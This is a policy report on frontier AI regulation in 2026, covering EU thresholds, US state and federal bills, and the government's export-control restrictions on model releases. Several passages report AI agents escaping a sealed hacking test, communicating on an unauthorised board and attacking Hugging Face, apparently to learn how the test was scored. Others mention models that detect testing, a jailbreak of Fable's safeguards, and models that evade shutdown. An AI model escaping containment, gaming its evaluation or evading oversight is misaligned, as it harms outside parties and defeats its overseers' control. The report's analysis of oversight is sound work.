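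Wang and colleagues still accept technical triggers, such as a compute threshold, when three conditions are met: rules about uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. One of their comparisons is to nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities instead of waiting to punish whoever causes a meltdown.

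### The case for regulating them

The EU's second level of duties seems to meet these conditions, at least for the worst risks. The strongest evidence is the series of hacks in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI itself, so a law about uses would have had no customer to regulate, only OpenAI. The incidents also make loss of control much harder to dismiss as speculation, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

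Other harms involve customers, but customers cannot prevent them. The maker of a legal app cannot stop criminals from stealing the model from its developer, and it can do little about someone else using the same model to plan a biological attack. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the last chance to catch a dangerous ability comes before release.

Supervising a few developers is also much easier than supervising everyone who uses their models. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people, who could plausibly get to know several dozen companies but not the millions of businesses that use AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the few companies at the top of the supply chain greatly influence everyone below them, and do not want to excuse these companies from responsibility for harms further down.

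The EU was right to regulate uses as well as models, because a Model Report will not reveal whether an employer's chatbot rejects older applicants. Rules for models are still needed, since auditing that employer would not show whether the model can help to make a virus. The first level of duties is harder to defend as a last resort, because copyright disputes are not catastrophes. But these duties mainly make providers share information they already have, some of which customers need to meet their own obligations.

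### Why training compute has become a weaker proxy

Even someone who accepts rules for models can doubt that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is the right threshold. Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against the company's use of chips. For several years it was also a fairly good guide to ability, because developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data.

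Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, have weakened that link. They work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems with more time. The extra computing happens when somebody uses the model, so it does not count towards the threshold.

Producing a token takes about 2N operations, because the computer makes a prediction without adjusting the parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the table, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many. A user could also run the model on the same problem a thousand times and keep the best result. In every case, the training compute is still 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the model's position under the Act is the same.

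Training reasoning models causes another problem. Developers have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises, and reinforce the approaches that work. The compute used for this counts as training compute, but a relatively small amount can greatly improve a model's performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 reasoning model on a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the base model, a third of the EU threshold. Yet R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

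Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The Act counts compute spent generating artificial training data, but a company that buys the outputs from a competitor may not know how much compute went into them.

Moving the threshold would not solve this. A lower one would cover more models like R1 but also many that pose no unusual danger, while a higher one would exclude more of the capable small models. Counting the compute used to run a model would not work either, because that amount depends on the customer. It is especially hard to predict when the weights are public, since anyone can run the model for as long as they can afford.

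Testing models' abilities directly is more promising, but a regulator has to know which models to test, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A compute threshold is probably best used as a first filter. The AI Office could assume that models above it need scrutiny and rely on test results, user numbers and warnings from the Scientific Panel to find dangerous ones below it. The Act already allows all of this. Some American laws add a criterion based on the developer's size, which is harder to avoid by training more efficiently.

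## American laws aimed at the developers of frontier models

The EU mainly uses the amount of computing that went into a model to decide which developers owe its strictest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should base those duties on the company instead. Under their proposal, a developer that spent more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would have to manage the risks of everything it did, whichever models it built. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

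American lawmakers have adopted about half of this idea. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have written several bills. Most of these measures use training compute to identify frontier models and put heavier duties on richer developers.

### The case for regulating companies

Part of the case is that compute thresholds can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

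Compute is also getting harder to measure. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the wasted computation counts. They would also have to decide whether a much more efficient model designed by an existing one should have the same legal status as the original. A company's yearly research spending raises fewer such questions and changes more slowly.

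The other part of the case is that many dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own one model that acts skilfully on its own and another that knows a lot about pathogens, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one at a time makes sense.

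Rules could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability, but this would reward developers for not testing for one. Regulators rely on the companies for much of what they know about these abilities, so less testing would leave regulators knowing less too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't favor regulating uses either, at least for frontier risks, because a customer can hardly detect that a model learned to deceive people during training. They also think rules about uses can burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules on uses, and they leave narrow systems out of their proposal.

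### Small developers and entrenched large ones

A spending test can miss dangerous models built by small developers. For example, it would miss most of the universities that make biological design models.

Supporters can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. If regulators can see what those companies have found, they get some warning before cheaper copies arrive. That warning is useful, but it does not give regulators control over the copies. A company-based rule therefore needs to be combined with something like DNA screening to address the dangers that small developers can also create.

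Critics also worry that such rules would entrench the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the opposite, because a high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. They are probably right about the direct costs, but a growing company might sell itself to a larger rival rather than take on the duties alone. A regulator that deals with the same few firms for years may also adopt their view of the industry. Governments continue to supervise banks even though both problems arise there.

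### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

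SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. SB 53 is milder and mostly requires them to explain what they are doing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

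*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the American advocacy group ARI, calls the state laws necessary first steps but points out that they do not guarantee good frameworks. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it perfectly.

### Company safety frameworks

The frameworks began as voluntary policies. Most tie safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company promises to block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model rated "High" in a category such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development, when the company may already be using it internally.

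Companies have treated their promises differently in 2026. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Shelving the release presumably cost OpenAI money, which suggests that its standards influenced its decision to some degree.

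In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited the decision in an open letter. The usual argument for such a change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead. That may well be true, but it also means that companies are least likely to keep voluntary promises when competition is strongest, which is when the public most needs them to.

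State law would not have prevented the change, because SB 53 only requires a developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards that rise over time, so that companies could no longer revise their safety commitments at will.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses that a company's own report leaves out. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its October review, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR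 also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, which a regulator with only the published report could not have known.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

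The July text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's threshold. The bill then sorts developers into three levels, and each level adds to the duties of the one below:

- A **frontier developer** has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a report when it releases a model, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
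- A **large frontier developer** has also, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the department. It must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It must also pay for continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

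Imagine a start-up called Larkspur that raises a great deal of money before it has anything to sell.

| Year | Largest training run | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | None | $0.9 billion | Not covered |
| 2028 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $20 million | $4 billion | Frontier |
| 2029 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $800 million | $11 billion | Large |
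| 2031 | 10<sup>27</sup> | $7 billion | $25 billion | Very large |

In 2028, Larkspur has spent $4 billion and has a frontier model, but it earns so little that it doesn't need a safety framework or have to send the government summaries of its internal use. If it never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it either, and its only substantial duty is to report incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan's simpler test, based on spending alone, would cover Larkspur if it spent more than $1 billion in a single year. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test for the large level.

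The bill also lets officials raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Raising them may be sensible as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the thresholds. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction.

### Independent verifiers

An auditor checks each year whether a large developer follows its framework. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier may see unredacted documents and question staff, and it must report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then gives its opinion of the plan. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic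 risk, it must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

To be "good enough" under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 5%, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

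This test also permits more risk from a more useful model. Medical regulators accept a similar trade-off for drugs, but a patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to benefit from it. The victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model. A limit on total risk, regardless of the model's benefits, would protect them better, though verifiers would still have to estimate the same uncertain probabilities.

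Independence is another difficulty, since the developer chooses the verifier. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and lets officials revoke the licence of any that approve unsafe models. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this level of protection removes a strong reason to be careful.

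There may not be enough verifiers, since ARI says no healthy market for them exists. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have a year from the first suitable licence before they must hire a verifier. That duty could start about 18 months after the law passed if the department licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules, but it would never start if no suitable verifier applied.

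ARI would start with government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve staff who supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers would join later. Eventually two would examine each type of risk, and the government would assign one of them. This system would take longer to build but wouldn't depend on a market that may not appear. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, takes a more favourable view of the bill and praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

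### Emergency orders and penalties

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model that evades control. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release.

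A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must usually give the company a chance to respond first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding each time to renew it. The company can ask for a hearing at the department within ten days of a provisional order, but it generally can't go to court until there is a final one. A provisional order that expires without being followed by a final one might therefore never come before a judge.

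Under ARI's alternative, the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That would protect companies better, but give officials three days to understand a system its developer may not understand. A compromise would keep the 45 days and let a judge review the order after about a week.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors did this because the administration had recently restricted releases under laws written for other purposes. LawAI, which studies AI and the law, objects that the affected companies received no due process.

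Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to ten years in prison, which might be a stronger deterrent than the fines. Most other violations carry a maximum fine of $1 million a day. At that rate, a single violation would take more than three years to reach $1.2 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

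### What happens to state laws

The July bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

States could still regulate how people use AI. New York City's hiring law would remain in force because it regulates employers, and so would general laws on consumer protection and civil rights. States could also keep protecting children from harmful AI systems.

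Developers have a fair complaint about following three slightly different sets of rules for the same model. One national report would take less work to write and be easier for the public to find. But Congress has been slower to act than the states, and a federal law that overrides state laws could leave the country stuck with rules written for 2026. The override in the earlier draft also worried allies of state lawmakers because it was broader. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this override could displace several state laws on developers, including the three on frontier models.

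Trahan has since changed course. In November she released a summary of an updated bill, according to Targeted News Service. The new version does not override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so federal rules would be a minimum. This seems the better arrangement while nobody knows which rules work, although overriding state laws is the main thing that many companies want from a federal law.

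### Internal use and the Hugging Face break-in

If a developer uses a flawed model internally to help build the next one, the flawed model could sabotage its successor or weaken the company's security. ARI therefore wants quarterly reports to the government on how far developers have automated their research and how well people still supervise it.

Developers can reasonably object that such reports would contain their most valuable secrets, and that a government office that held them would attract spies. To address this, the FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need. The reports could still leak, but the events of July 2026 made secrecy harder to defend.

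That month, two of OpenAI's most advanced models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in what it believed was a sealed environment. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

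SB 53 was in force at the time, and OpenAI was large enough to be subject to all of its requirements. The company had to have a framework that covered the risks of internal use, and to send California summaries of its assessments of those risks, but the law does not require the assessments to be good.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, may not have required OpenAI to report the most alarming incident of the law's first year. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform causes neither. OpenAI might have had to report under another part of the definition, such as the one about models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

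The FRONTIER Act omits the injury requirement. It would require a report for any loss of control over a frontier model, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, and a company might argue that it had not lost control of a model it could still switch off. Congress should specify that an escape from a test counts as a loss of control.

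An outside verifier might have helped more than a report, because it could have examined the test environment beforehand. A verifier that knew about the RubyGems escape in May would have had good reason to ask whether OpenAI's next test was secure. The bill's emergency power would probably not have applied, since the break-in seems to have fallen well short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

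In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, began pushing to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This would address the cause more directly than any reporting deadline. Biologists already follow containment rules that depend on which dangerous pathogen they are handling. Developers could follow similar rules for hacking tests, such as cutting off internet access and having a person monitor the test with the ability to stop it.

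### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill about stopping models that misbehave. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes its main terms. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to report incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

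The grounds for an order include a model that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the break-in? | Perhaps not, as nobody was hurt | Almost certainly, within 72 hours | Probably |
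| Have a means of shutdown? | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Yes |
| Could officials order a halt? | No | Probably not, as the damage was too small | Probably, for loss of control |

The duty to build a shutdown mechanism is more useful than the power to order its use. Hundreds of agents can do a lot of damage while three senior officials consult one another, whereas an engineer at the company could stop them in minutes. The engineer has to notice the attack first, so the mechanism needs good monitoring. A shutdown mechanism would also do little about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, or one whose weights anyone can download.

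The two bills would need some reconciling. The FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to the Commerce Department alone, and bars other officials from using other laws for the same purpose unless those laws expressly refer to it. Commerce has more experience with AI models, and Homeland Security with cyberattacks. Either could probably do the job, but a company should not have to work out which one to obey during an emergency.

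### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Foreseeability is often hard to prove in cases about general-purpose models, but it should be easier here. OpenAI ran the test, the test was about hacking, and its models had escaped from another test two months earlier. OpenAI could argue that it had tried to isolate the agents and that nobody expected so many of them to cooperate.

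The suit could also produce an outside judgement of whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 does not provide. A court can demand internal records, and its reasoning would guide other developers. But courts are slow, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times by the time this one decides. A suit also depends on harm having already happened, and the state could not have counted on the break-in doing as relatively little harm as it did.

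### Congress in December 2026

No federal law on frontier developers had passed by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the autumn. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, would let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

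Among other senators, John Kennedy proposed an AI kill switch bill, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators expected none of these bills to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

The proposals became stricter after the midterm elections. Hashim and colleagues compare Trahan's revised bill with two new ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

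| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main instrument | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government testing and safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |

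The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating how developers use their own models. Developers would have to pass tests before using a model internally, and the government could limit how fast they increased its abilities or how much of their research they automated. Most of these rules would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills. It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte had not joined Trahan's new version.

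Stricter bills would not necessarily have prevented the July break-in. Requiring a licence before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing, and requiring a test before internal use does not help if the test itself is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would at least make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, so Hugging Face could seek compensation. That would give developers a financial reason to secure their tests even if no official inspected them.

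Frontier developers may need outside safety checks before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told them to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, although no system for licensing auditors is in place yet. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, and the public seems receptive. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, although respondents did not have to say who should run the tests.

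## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

While Congress debated bills on frontier models, the Trump administration began controlling which models companies could release, although no AI law gave it that power. In June 2026 it used export-control rules to force two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. In August it agreed on a review process with the leading developers but kept the terms secret.

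### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at finding software flaws that hackers exploit. The company said Mythos had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners.

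The administration had promised not to interfere with the industry, but Mythos seems to have changed some minds. In May the Commerce Department agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Officials also drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. President Trump rejected the draft because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

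Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, which describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
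2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order says that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although some press reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, or say when everyone else gets access or what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after 30 days.

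### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days later the government took a much stronger measure. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

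The letter followed a warning from Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards, and its chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It adds that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find.

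Commerce eased the ban for some trusted partners before lifting it on 30 June, and both models were available again by 1 July.

OpenAI had planned a public launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave the go-ahead for a public launch, and OpenAI released the models the next day.

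The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But an unnamed source in the same report, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said that companies would now need explicit government approval for their early-access partners.

### How export-control law reached a hosted model

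Under American export rules, sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the "deemed export" rule treats this as an export to Canada.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also immediately require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. It does not have to announce the requirement or ask for public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

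It is doubtful whether the law stretches that far. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only an answer. The government could argue that the export is one of three things:

- The weights: these are the clearest example of technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.
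- The answers: export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A sufficiently dangerous answer might therefore count, but Lutnick's letter named the models and not particular answers.
- Access to the model: this is what the letter restricted, but the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

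The government might reply that access can give away the technology, because a foreign rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not finished programs, even though a programmer can, with enough effort, reconstruct the source code from a finished program.

The rules Lutnick cited also fit poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but his letter applied to users from every foreign country, including allies. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government needs clear permission from Congress for a step this important.

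### What a licensing law would add

Rasser, a former AI executive who works on technology policy, wants Congress to create a security review agency. Under his proposal, the agency would normally review a frontier model in the 30 days before release. After an urgent warning, it would have 72 hours to check the warning before imposing a temporary order. It would then have to give the company a full written decision within 30 days.

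| | The June letter | Rasser's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | Standards and remedies based on the severity of the risk |
| Reasons | No details of the security concern | Written findings, including an unclassified version |
| How a company could object | Negotiate, or sue on untested legal grounds | Ask a court to review the order |
| How long it lasts | Until officials lift it | It lapses if the agency misses its deadlines |
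| Role of Congress | Questions afterwards | Sets the powers, funds the agency and decides whether to renew it |

The range of remedies matters as much as the procedure. Under Rasser's plan, a developer could fix a narrow jailbreak and monitor the model, while a more serious problem might justify limiting who could use it. In June, the government applied a restriction meant for foreigners that also cut off Americans. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials issue emergency orders, a power designed for the purpose.

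On 18 June, House members wrote to Lutnick to ask about the legal basis for the controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order, which makes it hard for companies to regard that process as voluntary.

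### The secret framework and the September commitment

The administration finished the framework for these reviews at the start of August and discussed it with leading developers at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the secret parts include the thresholds and which models the framework covers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, and that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

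Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government still had not released the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The government has good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to do well or badly on them. But it could still disclose who must take the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a threshold based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

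On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Its four points centre on independent audits and strong internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). CBS News describes the terms as voluntary (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

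The commitment's signatories are public, so journalists and customers can hold them to their word. But the commitment has no legal force, and it does not replace the August framework or limit the government's use of export controls. A developer that signs it can still face a secret review backed by the threat of those controls.

### Was the government right to intervene?

Critics say the government has created a licensing system without a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. Officials could secretly give one political party an advanced model before an election and refuse it to the other, or delay one company's product while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested.

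These examples are hypothetical, but there were grounds for suspicion in June. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The delay to GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence that the government was not simply retaliating against Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. Before sending the letter, officials had also asked Anthropic to act, so the main difference between the two cases may be that OpenAI agreed. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was fair or retaliatory.

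Large developers may gain from such a system. Just Security notes that they help to design the framework and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors must try to win officials' favour. The administration's political opponents are not the only critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

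Defenders of the June letter can say that the government had to act quickly. Officials had received a specific warning about a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem (though it also makes its own AI models). If the jailbreak worked as Sacks described, criminals could have used Fable to attack hospitals or payment networks while officials spent months writing a rule. Publishing the details might also have taught other people how to perform the jailbreak. The break-in at Hugging Face the following month made the general danger harder to dismiss. In August, senators from both parties cited it in a letter that said the government "cannot be passive", according to Spencer Fane.

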